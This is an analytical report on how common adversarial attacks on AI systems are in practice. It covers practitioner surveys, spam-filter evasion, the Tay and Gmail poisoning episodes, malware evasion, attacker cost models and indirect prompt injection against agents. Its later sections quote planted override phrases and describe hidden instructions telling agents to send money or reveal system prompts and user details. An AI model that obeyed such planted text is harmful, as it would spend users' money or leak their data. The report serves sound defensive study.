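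Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals in security or machine learning for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, the most recent and smallest of the studies. Five (42 percent) said they had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects, but with so few respondents the confidence interval runs from about 19 to 68 percent. The question did not cover whether anyone had exploited those vulnerabilities. One participant, for instance, was concerned that an attacker could easily evade the stage at which a defensive system picks out the features of its input.

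The paper dates from February 2026, but Kakkad and colleagues recruited some of the professionals at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and others through a university's alumni network, so it is weak evidence about the AI agents of 2026. The "academia" of the title consists of 15 students who tried out two training exercises, so the paper does not compare companies' experience of attacks with what academic researchers know. Its finding about worry only partly agrees with the 2022 survey. Participants with a security background were more concerned about attacks, much as staff at IT security companies had been in 2022. But the paper found no significant link between concern and a machine learning background, whereas in 2022 participants who knew about machine learning were significantly more worried about evasion and membership inference. With only 12 people, the newer study could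 easily have missed such a link.

These studies show how much a headline figure depends on the wording of the question. In one small group, 42 percent said yes when asked about "vulnerabilities". In a larger group, 17.3 percent said yes when asked about "circumventions", and only 3.6 percent could describe an attack on machine learning. A company that sells protection for AI could get an alarming percentage by asking its customers about "incidents involving AI" and never asking what happened. That figure might be an accurate count of the answers but useless as an estimate of how common evasion, poisoning or prompt injection is.

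### Why practitioners dismissed the threat

In the 2022 survey, people who called an attack irrelevant to their work could explain why, and between 40 and 51 did so for each attack. Three kinds of reasons came up for every attack.

| Attack | Attacker has no access | Does not fit this use | Doubts about the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 14 | 9 | 8 |
| Evasion | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Membership inference | 3 | 10 | 3 |
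| Model stealing | 7 | 13 | 3 |

Many of the explanations were specific and sensible. One participant, whose training data came from the company's own clinical studies, thought outsiders were very unlikely to be able to interfere with that data. Another, who worked with podcasts, said that several distributors stored the audio, so an attacker would have to corrupt the files at more than one of them. Others said they updated their models so often that a stolen copy would soon be worth little. For membership inference, nine people said their data was not sensitive anyway.

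*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) provides data for checking the claim about access. Between April and July 2023, the researchers asked 271 practitioners which parts of their AI systems an outsider could reach. The questionnaire was again anonymous, and 70 people left some of it blank. The researchers did not give it to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT.

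Practitioners had some reason to think they were safe from poisoning. About 72 percent said that outsiders could not reach their training data, and only 6.6 percent said that it was public. But a company can lock its own copy of data that it collected from sources anyone can add to. Of the participants with inaccessible training data, at least 42 percent had taken some of it from public sources. Nearly half of all participants also adapted a model that someone else had trained, and an attacker could poison such a model before the company downloaded it.

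Lack of access is a much weaker reason to doubt the threat of evasion and model stealing. Around 35 percent of participants ran systems that let outsiders submit inputs and see the results, which is enough for many versions of either attack. Just under 16 percent set no limit on the number of queries. Only about 4 percent also exposed the model itself, which would make evasion easier and leave no need to steal the model.

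Grosse and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found few incidents partly because few settings are vulnerable. This is plausible for poisoning, but it can't fully explain why so few evasion cases are reported. About a third of the systems were open to evasion, yet only three of the 139 people in the earlier survey reported a case. The two samples differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that attackers were not interested, that companies did not notice attacks, or both.

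To find out whether companies would notice an attack, the researchers asked participants to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to detect one. The answers centred on 50, with a quarter below about 25 and a quarter above about 75. The researchers discarded the question because they thought the answers carried too little information. The question may have been badly designed, but the answers could also look like this if many participants had no idea how likely they were to detect an attack.

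The claim that attackers lack a motive is harder to test. Grosse and colleagues could not thoroughly study what the attackers wanted in the 32 incidents they assembled, because published accounts usually left out crucial information about the company and its AI application. Practitioners who doubted that anyone had a motive were mostly reasoning from their own case. One participant in the start-up interviews, who worked in medicine, could not see what anyone would gain from fooling the company's model. There may well be nothing to gain when a model only advises a doctor, but the doubt becomes less reasonable as the model controls more.

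### Do these reasons hold for AI agents?

The surveys mostly concern models that sort, score or predict, in systems where the owner decides who may submit an input. An agent that reads email or web pages, however, routinely takes in text from strangers. If a company's finance department uses an assistant that reads invoices and prepares payments, for example, anyone who can send the department an invoice can include instructions that the model will read. The company's engineers could still say in good faith that attackers have no access, because outsiders cannot log in to the assistant, inspect the model or alter the training data.

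The 2023 survey did have a similar category, in which outsiders could submit inputs but could not see the outputs. It covered 7.4 percent of cases. That restriction hampers someone who needs to see a model's answers to refine an attack or copy the model. It is less of an obstacle to someone who hides an instruction in an invoice, because the payment will arrive if the trick works. The attacker can also practice on his own assistant, especially if he can rent the same underlying model.

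Attackers' motives also change, depending on what the system is allowed to do. Fooling a podcast classifier only gets a podcast wrongly labelled, but fooling the payment assistant might get an attacker money, and fooling an agent with access to a mailbox might get them passwords or contracts. A company can expand what an agent is allowed to do by changing its settings, without changing the model. If the company judged in January that the system would not interest attackers, that assessment may be out of date by March if the assistant gained access to the bank account in February.

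Some of the practitioners' defences carry over better to agents. Several had dismissed poisoning because a person checked the training data. The equivalent for an agent is an employee who approves each payment, which can stop a fraudulent transfer if the employee checks the details instead of approving requests out of habit. An agent that reads only documents written by trusted staff and cannot send anything out also gives an outsider little opportunity or reason to attack.

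## Do attackers use the methods that researchers study?

Huge numbers of attackers have been trying to get past machine-learning filters for about two decades, mostly with tricks that need no mathematics. There is much less evidence that criminals use the computed attacks common in the research literature. One likely explanation is that these attacks take a lot of resources, but good ones may also go unnoticed.

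### The long record of spam

*The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, is an early account of how Google used machine learning to protect Gmail. It reports that spammers regularly tested whether their messages got through. In a determined campaign, such as phishing aimed at one bank's customers, spammers could change the content every hour as Google responded. The paper warns against sorting users' spam folders by how suspicious each message looked, because a spammer with a Gmail account could use the order to see which drafts were closest to passing.

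According to Wikipedia's article on adversarial machine learning, John Graham-Cumming showed at a conference in January 2004 that a machine-learning spam filter could be used to find words that would get a spam email past another such filter. Spammers also add harmless words, but they can choose them by guesswork. Bursztein's *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) describes a spammer who noticed that Gmail displayed only the last copy of an attachment that appeared several times in an email. He added a first part full of reputable web domains, which the filter would read but the recipient would not see.

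Spammers also use lookalike letters and invisible characters, according to Google (2023). Gmail switched its spam model to a method of converting text into numbers that is less affected by such changes, and its spam detection rate rose by 38 percent. Google did not say how much of that gain came from catching deliberately altered text.

Hiding harmless text in an email is now called text salting. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* drew on more than a year of email, starting in March 2024, and found hidden content far more often in spam and other malicious messages than in legitimate ones. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) reported more than a million salted phishing emails since April, all from one campaign offering fake retail rewards. Over the past year, Barracuda had also seen attackers increasingly using salting to confuse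 filters built on large language models. Barracuda sells email security, and its figure counts emails detected, so it does not show how many reached an inbox or cost anyone money.

### Why counts of attacks often omit spam

Spam seldom appears in discussions of how often people attack AI, even though much of it fits the formal definition of evasion. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) gives three conditions for an adversarial example, the altered input used in evasion: the alteration leaves the true answer unchanged, the model was right about the original, and the model is wrong about the altered version. It doesn't matter how the attacker found the alteration. So a salted phishing email qualifies if it gets through and would have been blocked without the salt.

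Investigators rarely have a version of the email without the hidden text to test. They may also be unable to tell which part of the filter failed. Gmail, for example, combines several classifiers with a system that scores senders' reputations. eSecurity Planet's *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* notes that the senders in the Barracuda case also used web domains set up to pass authentication checks, so the hidden text may have been only a small part of why any given message got through.

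Some researchers deliberately exclude simple attacks. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, dropped cases from their review if people had carried out the attack without computational help. That is reasonable for a study of computed attacks, but it leaves out most of what attackers are known to do. Attacks on AI systems number in the millions if spam is included, but the public record has only a few clear cases of other attacks. Spam meets the definition of an attack used here, but it needs to be counted separately because the amount of spam can't be used to estimate how often people tamper with other systems, such as medical models.

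### Tay and other poisoning cases

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016. People could talk to it on Twitter and two messaging apps, and it learned new language from those conversations. O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad* reports that within hours, someone on the forum 4chan posted a link to Tay's account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages. Users discovered that Tay would repeat anything after the words "repeat after me", and CNN (2016) reported that others found ways to make it agree with hateful statements.

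According to PromptRiskDB, a website that reposts MITRE's case studies, the abuse skewed the data Tay was learning from, and Tay began producing similar material, even to users who had done nothing to provoke it. Microsoft deleted the worst tweets, but this was not enough, and it took Tay offline after less than 16 hours, as Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025) recounts. Tay had by then tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

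Tay is a confirmed compromise and probably, at least in part, a case of poisoning. The 4chan post is good evidence of intent, and Microsoft, which withdrew the product and was publicly embarrassed, called the episode a "coordinated attack". It is less certain how much of the episode was poisoning. If Tay repeated a slur because a user told it to, that is closer to prompt injection, since the bot need not have learned anything. Only unprompted abuse would show that users had changed the model. MITRE reports that Tay did produce unprompted abuse, but Microsoft blamed a "specific vulnerability" and, as The Next Web (2016) noted, did not explain what it was.

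Spammers who attack Gmail's filter have a clearer financial motive. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam", hoping that the filter would learn to let it through. Google saw at least four large attempts of this kind between late November 2017 and early 2018. Andrew Moore may have had attacks like these in mind when he testified to the Senate about poisoning at Google.

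The spammers used a method close to one in the research literature. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, had shown that an attacker who controlled 1 percent of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a filter that learns from examples, useless. Gmail would be a harder target. Bursztein recommends limiting how much any one user or group can contribute to the training data, and testing each new version of a filter on a fixed set of messages before releasing it. He does not report whether any of the four attempts changed what Gmail let through, so they count only as attempts in the wild.

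Another of MITRE's cases, also on PromptRiskDB, concerns a platform where security companies share malware. It received many samples of one ransomware family in a short time, and investigators found that someone had used a program to turn a single file into many variants. Some would not run, but the platform still classified them as ransomware. Antivirus models trained on such files could learn the wrong patterns. Whoever made the variants may have intended this, but a person experimenting with the program could have left the same traces.

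### Fraud against face checks, and malware

The best-documented loss from evasion came from an attack on a foreign tax authority's face-recognition system. MITRE put the loss at over $77 million. According to Raff and colleagues, who place the office in China and cite a 2021 press report, the criminals stole photographs of other people and used deepfakes to imitate the responses of a live person. Once they had passed the face check, they invoiced the government under the stolen identities. Their method was simpler than most in the research literature because they showed the system a convincing picture of the right face instead of searching for a pattern of pixels that the model would misread.

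Malware authors also have a cheap alternative in packing, which scrambles a program's contents so that scanners can't recognise it. Raff and colleagues point out that packing is easy to buy and gets past modern antivirus products. Bursztein describes underground services that pack files automatically, some with a warranty, and others that test a file against all the antivirus programs on the market.

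More technical attacks on malware detectors work, but the known examples come from researchers. In 2019, two researchers took apart Cylance's antivirus product and found text that its model associated with safe programs. Adding this text to malware made the model classify it as harmless. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable* (2025) showed that changing a few bytes of a file could fool a detection system in real use. On the ladder of evidence, both are flaws shown in live products.

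### What Apruzzese and colleagues found

In research on evasion, the altered input x′ must usually stay within a small distance ε of the original input x (‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε). An attacker with a copy of the model can compute its gradient, which shows how each pixel or byte affects the model's error, and change x in the direction that increases the error most. An attacker without a copy can estimate the gradient from the model's confidence scores on many queries, or train a substitute model and hope that an attack on it also works on the real one.

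Apruzzese and colleagues, including researchers at Meta, Norton and the AI security company Robust Intelligence, argued that real attackers seldom use the methods that researchers study. In August 2022 they searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports, and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They also quoted a 2020 prediction by Gartner, a research firm, that about 30 percent of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022, but they found nothing close to that.

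Their first case study describes how Facebook blocks spam. Suppose a spammer wants to post a pornographic image with a link. Facebook first checks whether a script is doing the posting, which also blocks the rapid series of queries that many published attacks require. It then checks whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether it behaves like a spammer's, for instance by posting too fast. A model examines the image last, so an attack that fools the model would still fail if the account looked fake. A blocked spammer doesn't know which check caught him, and the same post may get a different response next time.

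The second case study was a direct search for computed attacks. A security company's phishing detector used several image models to examine screenshots of web pages. In July 2022, it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as too uncertain to decide without a human. Each of these imitated one of the 40 most targeted web domains. Two of the researchers checked about 4,600 of them for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100 candidates.

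The phishers' tricks were simple, and none seemed to require computing gradients. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left out the company's name on 16. One page misspelled "Password" as "Passwrd". Many pages combined two or more tricks.

Simple methods also won a 2020 contest in which participants modified 50 pieces of malware to evade AI detectors. The best detector stopped 77 percent of the malware submitted against it, but the winning attackers got all 50 samples past every detector, mainly by embedding the malware inside another program.

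### Would anyone notice a computed attack?

The phishing study is good evidence that attackers use crude tricks with some success. It is weaker evidence that they use nothing else, because of how the researchers chose the pages. The detector passed a page to a human only when its confidence was low, so any page it misclassified as safe with high confidence would not have been in the sample. The researchers then picked out candidates by eye and may have missed computed changes, which attackers often design to be hard to see.

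For a rough estimate of how much this could matter, suppose that none of the 100 pages came from a computed attack, and that they were a random sample of the evasive pages marked uncertain. At 95 percent confidence, computed attacks could still account for up to about 3 percent of those pages. If pages from computed attacks were also only a tenth as likely as pages from crude ones to be marked uncertain, computed attacks could make up almost a quarter of all evasive pages. That is an upper limit, and the true share could easily be zero.

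Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged that it is extremely hard to prove whether an attacker made a given phishing page by computation or by an educated guess, and that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker. They relied partly on the economic argument that attackers would not pay for an elaborate method if a blurred logo worked.

There are other reasons to think that computed attacks were rare. Attackers could not query this detector directly, so they would have had to buy the company's product, publish a phishing page and wait to see whether it was blocked. Large campaigns also produce victims who complain. A better study would start with the pages that victims reported, select those that the detector had passed with high confidence, and check whether small changes to the images caused the errors.

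The paper's title also makes the contrast between researchers and criminals look sharper than it is. A spammer who sends 50 versions of a message to his own account and keeps the one that arrives, and a malware author who pays to test files against antivirus programs, are both searching for an input that the model gets wrong. They optimise their attacks by trial and error instead of computing gradients.

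### The attacker's calculation

An attacker who cares only about money will compare the expected gain from each method, pV − C, where p is the chance of success, V is the payoff and C is the cost, including the attacker's time and the risk of being caught.

Suppose a criminal wants to get a fake $20,000 payment out of a bank that uses an AI model to detect fraud. He could try a crude trick, such as giving the payment an innocent description and sending it at a busy time. He could train a copy of the model and use it to find payment details that score as safe. Or he could ignore the model and use ordinary phishing to trick an employee into releasing the money. All the numbers below are invented.

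| Method | Chance of success | Cost | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude trick | 5% | $100 | $900 |
| Optimised attack | 30% | $10,000 | −$4,000 |
| Ordinary phishing | 10% | $500 | $1,500 |

The optimised attack is the most likely to succeed, but it loses money on average. Phishing has the highest expected gain per attempt. A criminal with little money and many possible targets may prefer the crude trick, which earns $9 per dollar spent, compared with $3 for phishing.

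One of the numbers would have to change a lot for the optimised attack to beat phishing. Its cost would have to fall below $4,500, its chance of success would have to rise above 57.5 percent, or the payment would have to exceed $47,500. A chance that high may be unrealistic without inside knowledge of the model. Raff and colleagues cite tests in realistic settings where attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for those with full knowledge.

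Reusing the attack would help the criminal more. If building the copy of the model costs $9,800 and each attempt costs $200, the optimised attack overtakes phishing on the third attempt. The criminal therefore needs the same attack to keep working, and the bank can make this less likely by retraining its model or blocking patterns it has seen before. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar argument in an online discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them at scale. He also said that optimisation was cheap compared with building a tool that could produce varied attacks with no telltale signs in common.

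A 2021 phishing contest shows why researchers can misjudge how much effort an attack takes. Four teams got ten phishing pages past all seven AI detectors, and the organisers ranked them by who had used the fewest queries. The winners, a team of two, needed only 320 queries but did not finish until day 42. One person working alone finished on day 12 with 608. The fourth team used 9,982, but had automated them and probably spent little human effort. Researchers usually measure effort by the number of queries, which would make the fourth team's attack the hardest, but a criminal who could send unlimited queries might well find it the easiest.

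### Do companies need robust models?

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies do not need robust models, which attackers can't easily fool with altered inputs. They found that training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as training a standard model, and that robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

The paper's comparison of normal and robust models assumes that every attack on a normal model succeeds and that a robust model is no less accurate on attacks than on other inputs. Let A be the normal model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the two models break even at z = pA, ignoring the cost of the extra training. If the normal model is 95 percent accurate and 1 percent of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least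 94.05 percent accurate to match it.

Raff and colleagues acknowledge that some mistakes cost more than others. A bank can often recover money from an honest customer whose loan it should have refused, but not from a fraudster who has moved the money abroad. If an attack costs k times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same model gives a break-even loss of z = kpA/(1 − p + kp). With k = 100 and attacks at 1 percent of inputs, the bank could give up nearly 48 percentage points of accuracy and still break even. If one input in a million is an attack, it could give up only a hundredth of a point. The decision depends heavily on how common attacks are, which few companies know. Raff and colleagues suggest that companies estimate this by checking a random sample of the model's decisions by hand.

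They also recommend cheaper protections that have little to do with the model. A company can require a credit card before accepting queries, retrain the model regularly, or attach a cryptographic signature to each training example so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. They think that stronger identity checks, such as fingerprints or registration in person, could have prevented much of the Chinese tax fraud.

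Their case rests partly on how few real attacks they found. Of their eight supposedly real-world examples, six were academic experiments or flaws that outsiders reported to the owner. The other two were the tax fraud and a 2011 dispute in which Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying its search results. But they deliberately excluded simple attacks by people. They also put the likelihood of poisoning at roughly zero, which is hard to reconcile with four large attempts on Gmail in a few months. Gmail's new text component also partly contradicts their claim that robustness is expensive. It made the filter better at handling manipulated text, reduced false alarms by 19.4 percent and cut the model's use of Google's AI chips by 83 percent.

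Raff and colleagues did not expect their advice to hold forever. They warned that if companies improve only their ordinary security, attacking the models will eventually become the easiest way in. They already considered robust models worthwhile for governments, banks, and companies whose models other businesses build on.

### Will automation make optimised attacks pay?

Cheap AI tools could bring that day closer by doing the work of a skilled attacker. In the bank example, cutting the cost of the optimised attack from $10,000 to $1,000 would turn its expected loss of $4,000 into an expected gain of $5,000, well above what phishing earns. But AI can also improve phishing. If it doubled the chance that an employee falls for the message to 20 percent and reduced the cost to $50, phishing would earn $3,950. The cost of the optimised attack would then have to fall by about 80 percent, to less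 than $2,050, to earn more than phishing. Before, a fall of 55 percent would have been enough.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. The few-byte attack on a malware detector suggests that computed attacks can work on real products. But *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) lists practical obstacles to attacks on image models. JPEG compression can erase the alterations, the provider may notice the stream of queries, and the altered image may look wrong. AI tools could reduce the labour, but they would not by themselves give an attacker the target's parameters, which companies usually keep secret. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) calls attacks that need those parameters unrealistic against most real systems.

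Criminals' behaviour in this period mostly fits the view that crude methods still work well enough. The million emails that Barracuda detected used an old trick, though some of the filters it can confuse are new. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers used AI to automate ordinary break-ins, which makes these alternatives to optimised attacks easier to carry out.

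If optimised attacks become cheap, the underground services that Bursztein described would be an obvious place for them to spread. These services already test and disguise malware automatically for paying customers. A seller could add a program that searches for inputs an AI filter gets wrong, and buyers could use it without understanding the method.

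## How often are chatbots and AI agents manipulated through what they read?

Anyone who can put a sentence on a web page or in an email can attempt an indirect prompt injection. It requires no mathematics or access to the target, so it suits attackers who prefer simple methods. Searches published in 2026 found thousands of instructions to AI systems on the public web, but most were jokes, advertising or notices to data-collecting bots. Confirmed cases of an outsider taking control of an assistant in real use are far fewer.

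### From planted text to harm

An indirect prompt injection does harm only if someone plants the text, an AI agent reads it, the model follows it, the agent's permissions allow the action, and nothing else prevents the harm. For example, a web page might contain hidden text telling any AI to send $5,000 to a stranger. The text does no damage if no agent opens the page, if the model treats the text as part of the page and continues its task, or if the agent has no way to pay. Even if the agent can pay, the bank might block the transfer.

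Attackers can plant text on many pages and still compromise very few agents. Suppose, for illustration, that they plant text on 10,000 pages and at most one agent reads each page.

| Step | Invented chance of passing it | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| Someone plants the text | | 10,000 |
| An agent reads it | 20% | 2,000 |
| The model obeys | 2% | 40 |
| The agent's permissions allow the action | 10% | 4 |
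| Harm follows | 50% | 2 |

The expected number of harmful cases is the number of planted texts multiplied by all four chances, or 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2. Four agents carried out the instruction and were therefore compromised, but anyone counting planted texts would report 10,000 attacks.

One well-placed text can matter more than all of these. If 100,000 agents read a single popular page and the later chances stay the same, that page produces 200 compromises. The agents' responses are also not independent, because many of them run on the same model, so a particular sentence may work against nearly all of them or almost none. An average of two harmful cases a year could therefore mean many years with few or no cases and one year with a large number.

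Developers can make a model less likely to obey planted text, but they don't know how to guarantee that it won't. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, wrote that such manipulation is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on." The risk therefore depends heavily on what people allow their agents to do. A 2026 report by Menlo, an investment firm, found that 36 percent of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20 percent to financial accounts, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*.

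### What searches of the web found

The most detailed count covers the first step, planting the instructions. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and reviewed the matches by hand, grouping near-identical ones.

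More than half of the 27,860 matches were harmless text such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The other 12,075 were real instructions to AI systems, on 9,676 pages at 285 hosts. That is about eight in every million pages and 11 in every million hosts.

Khodayari and colleagues report a higher total in their summary, 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts, because they added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. The researchers retrieved only records that matched their search phrases, so these additions can't be used to calculate a rate. The additions are also repetitive. One template, which tells the AI to repeat a fixed piece of text forever, appears on 1,018 hosts, half of the total. It may be one person's work or a setting that many people copied.

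These figures are a minimum because the search could miss instructions that were disguised, worded in unfamiliar ways or written in other languages. It also could not find instructions on pages behind a login or in text shown only to AI agents.

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a similar search but gives much less detail about the results. Google repeatedly scanned Common Crawl, whose monthly editions hold two to three billion pages each. It looked for known phrases, had its Gemini model judge the purpose of each match, and then had people review the results. It reported a 32 percent rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026, but not how many there were or what share of all the injections they made up.

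Security companies have mostly published examples. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents* in March 2026, using data from the web traffic and pages the company monitors. It identifies 22 techniques that attackers used to write or hide their instructions. That number measures the variety of techniques rather than how often attacks happen, since one attacker can use many techniques on the same page.

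Forcepoint, another security company, published ten examples from a search of live websites for four phrases on 22 April 2026, the day before Google's post. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani classified each example by its apparent intent.

| Study | Data and period | Detection | Count | Share judged malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Half of Common Crawl, October 2025, plus two server search engines | 3,963 phrases, then manual review | 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts | About 1% ask for theft or destruction; 58–68% fall under the broader label "offensive" |
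| Google | Common Crawl, November 2025 to February 2026 | Phrases, then Gemini, then manual review | Not published | Not published; number up 32% |
| Unit 42 | Company telemetry, published March 2026 | In-house detection | 22 techniques | Severity rated by intent |
| Sewani | Live websites, published April 2026 | Four phrases, then analysis | 10 chosen examples | All ten treated as attacks |

The two security companies both describe the same website with a hidden instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal, so adding their cases together would count it twice.

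Examples can also make a pattern look more widespread than it is. One of Forcepoint's ten sites had hidden text telling the AI to send users to that site and then stop. Sewani calls this one of the most widely deployed patterns. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,262 copies of an instruction with nearly the same wording, but all were on one host, which was probably the same site.

### Jokes, notices and attempts at theft

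The number of malicious instructions depends mostly on whether researchers count attempts to annoy or block AI systems as malicious. Khodayari and colleagues sorted their 15,387 instructions by purpose, and some fell into more than one category.

| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
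| Make AI visitors reveal themselves | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the AI's task for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal information | 13 | 10 |

Disruption, promotion and theft, the categories labeled "offensive", together make up between 58 and 68 percent of the instructions, depending on how much they overlap. But the most common instruction is to return random numbers. A website owner who is tired of companies collecting his writing to train their models might add that line out of spite, without intending to steal anything.

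Only 13 instructions told the AI to reveal information it was supposed to keep private. Nine were for the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, and four were for other secrets. Another 157, which the table includes under disruption, contained commands such as orders to delete files or a database. Together, these make up about 1 percent of the total and appeared on no more than 151 pages, or about one in eight million of the 1.2 billion addresses searched.

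In the Common Crawl data, website owners had written 81 percent of the instructions themselves. Less than 2 percent came from users, for instance in comments, and most of the rest were in material such as job advertisements that other people had posted. An owner can reach only the agents that visit their own site, whereas an outsider who gets text onto someone else's popular site can reach many more. Injections were also less common on the 10,000 most popular domains than on lower-ranked ones.

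Google, by contrast, counted only attempts at theft and destruction as malicious. It put pranks, search manipulation and efforts to keep AI agents away in separate categories. One page meant to keep agents away would have sent them to another page whose text never ended, which Khodayari and colleagues would presumably have called offensive. Even among the cases it counted as malicious, Google mostly found individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. It saw few advanced attacks and took this as a sign that criminals had not yet adopted published research on a large scale.

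Unit 42 rates each case by how much harm it would do if it worked, because defenders seldom learn which instructions succeed. Telling an AI to print "cabbage" five million times is low severity, while telling it to delete a database is critical. The ratings are a sensible way for a security team to decide what to block first, but they are weak evidence of how dangerous the person behind an instruction is, since both instructions are equally easy to type and a prankster might write either.

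Several of Forcepoint's ten examples look less threatening when read closely. One was an instruction to write a poem about corn. Another was to credit the site's author and keep repeating the word "cows". A third was in a comment labelled "AI funnies", which Sewani suggests was a disguise, though the label may have been accurate. Another was an instruction to provide a secret API key (a password that lets one program use another) but not to reveal "the flag". Hacking puzzles usually call their prize "the flag", so the page may have been part of a contest.

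However, at least two of the ten, the PayPal instruction and a page meant to direct AI agents to a donation link, were aimed at getting money. An agent that obeyed would have spent its user's money even if the author had meant the instruction as a joke.

### Are attempts becoming more common?

The 32 percent rise that Google reported over three months would triple the number of malicious cases in a year if it continued. But Google did not publish the counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33. If the cases were independent, the November scan would have needed to find about 87 to make chance an unlikely explanation. Editions of Common Crawl also vary in size, and at the same rate of malicious cases per page, a scan of three billion pages should find 50 percent more cases than a scan of two billion. Google did not say whether it had adjusted for this.

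Much of the planted text is old. Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier archived copies of the pages they had found in October 2025, and 66 percent of the copies from a year before already had an injection. This does not show how fast the total grew, because their list left out any page whose owner had removed the text by October.

Later reports suggest growing interest from attackers seeking money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for this kind of attack. These reports fit Google's expectation that attempts would become more frequent and more sophisticated, but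 they cover only attempts and preparations and do not show how many agents paid.

Sources disagree about how organised these efforts are. Sewani thought the same templates appearing on several sites suggested organised tooling. However, Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* noted that neither Google nor Forcepoint had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of all instructions. Criminals sharing a toolkit would produce this pattern, but so would site owners copying an amusing line from each other.

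### How often do models obey?

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether planted text works. They took 100 different instructions from real pages and asked 13 models to summarise each page. Every model received each page in four formats, ranging from plain text to the web server's full response, for 5,200 trials in total.

The models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6 percent. Small models followed it 4.2 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for closed models such as OpenAI's GPT series. The rates were higher with plain text, at 3.9 percent overall and 8 percent for small models, because removing the page's code also removes the signs that a sentence was hidden from human readers.

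Some trials appeared to show resistance only because the model failed to produce a summary. About a quarter of trials with the full server response ended in an error, usually because the page was too long for the model. In six trials, the model pointed out the planted instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

The 1.6 percent figure doesn't measure how often real agents would obey such instructions. The researchers gave each distinct instruction equal weight, though a few templates are much more common on the web than the rest. The models only had to write summaries and had no tools for sending money or deleting files. Real products may have extra defences, but they may also give an attacker more than one chance.

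Most of the people who planted these instructions also weren't trying very hard. The low success rate of joke instructions does not show how well a skilled attacker would do, but it does help explain how thousands of planted instructions could exist without thousands of known victims.

### When a company planted the prompt

It is usually hard to identify who planted a piece of text, but in December 2026 a large company admitted responsibility. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer was using an AI agent with the official command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud provider. After about an hour, some of his ordinary requests began to return errors, and some of the error responses contained a long block of English text addressed to the agent.

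The text contained a request for the agent to send back the computer's login name, its public internet address, the developer's email address and the location of his project's code. The request also covered which AI model the agent ran on, what task it was doing and what instructions it was following. None of this related to the developer's own requests. He supplied none of it and posted what he had found on a forum.

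Alibaba Cloud said that the text was a security measure meant to separate suspicious traffic from normal use. According to the company, an agent had made requests so frequently that it triggered a check for automated abuse. The company promised to stop returning such measures as prompts. Its account does not explain why the developer had also received the text after a single request. There is no sign that any agent sent the information, and the company did not say whether it had received any.

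Under the definition used here, this was an attempted attack in the wild, because the text was meant to get an AI system to disclose information that its user had not agreed to share. Alibaba Cloud would presumably disagree, and companies have good reasons to look for automated abuse. Many website owners ask AI visitors to include a particular word in their replies, which is milder because it reveals only that the visitor is an AI. Alibaba Cloud also asked for details about the user and his work.

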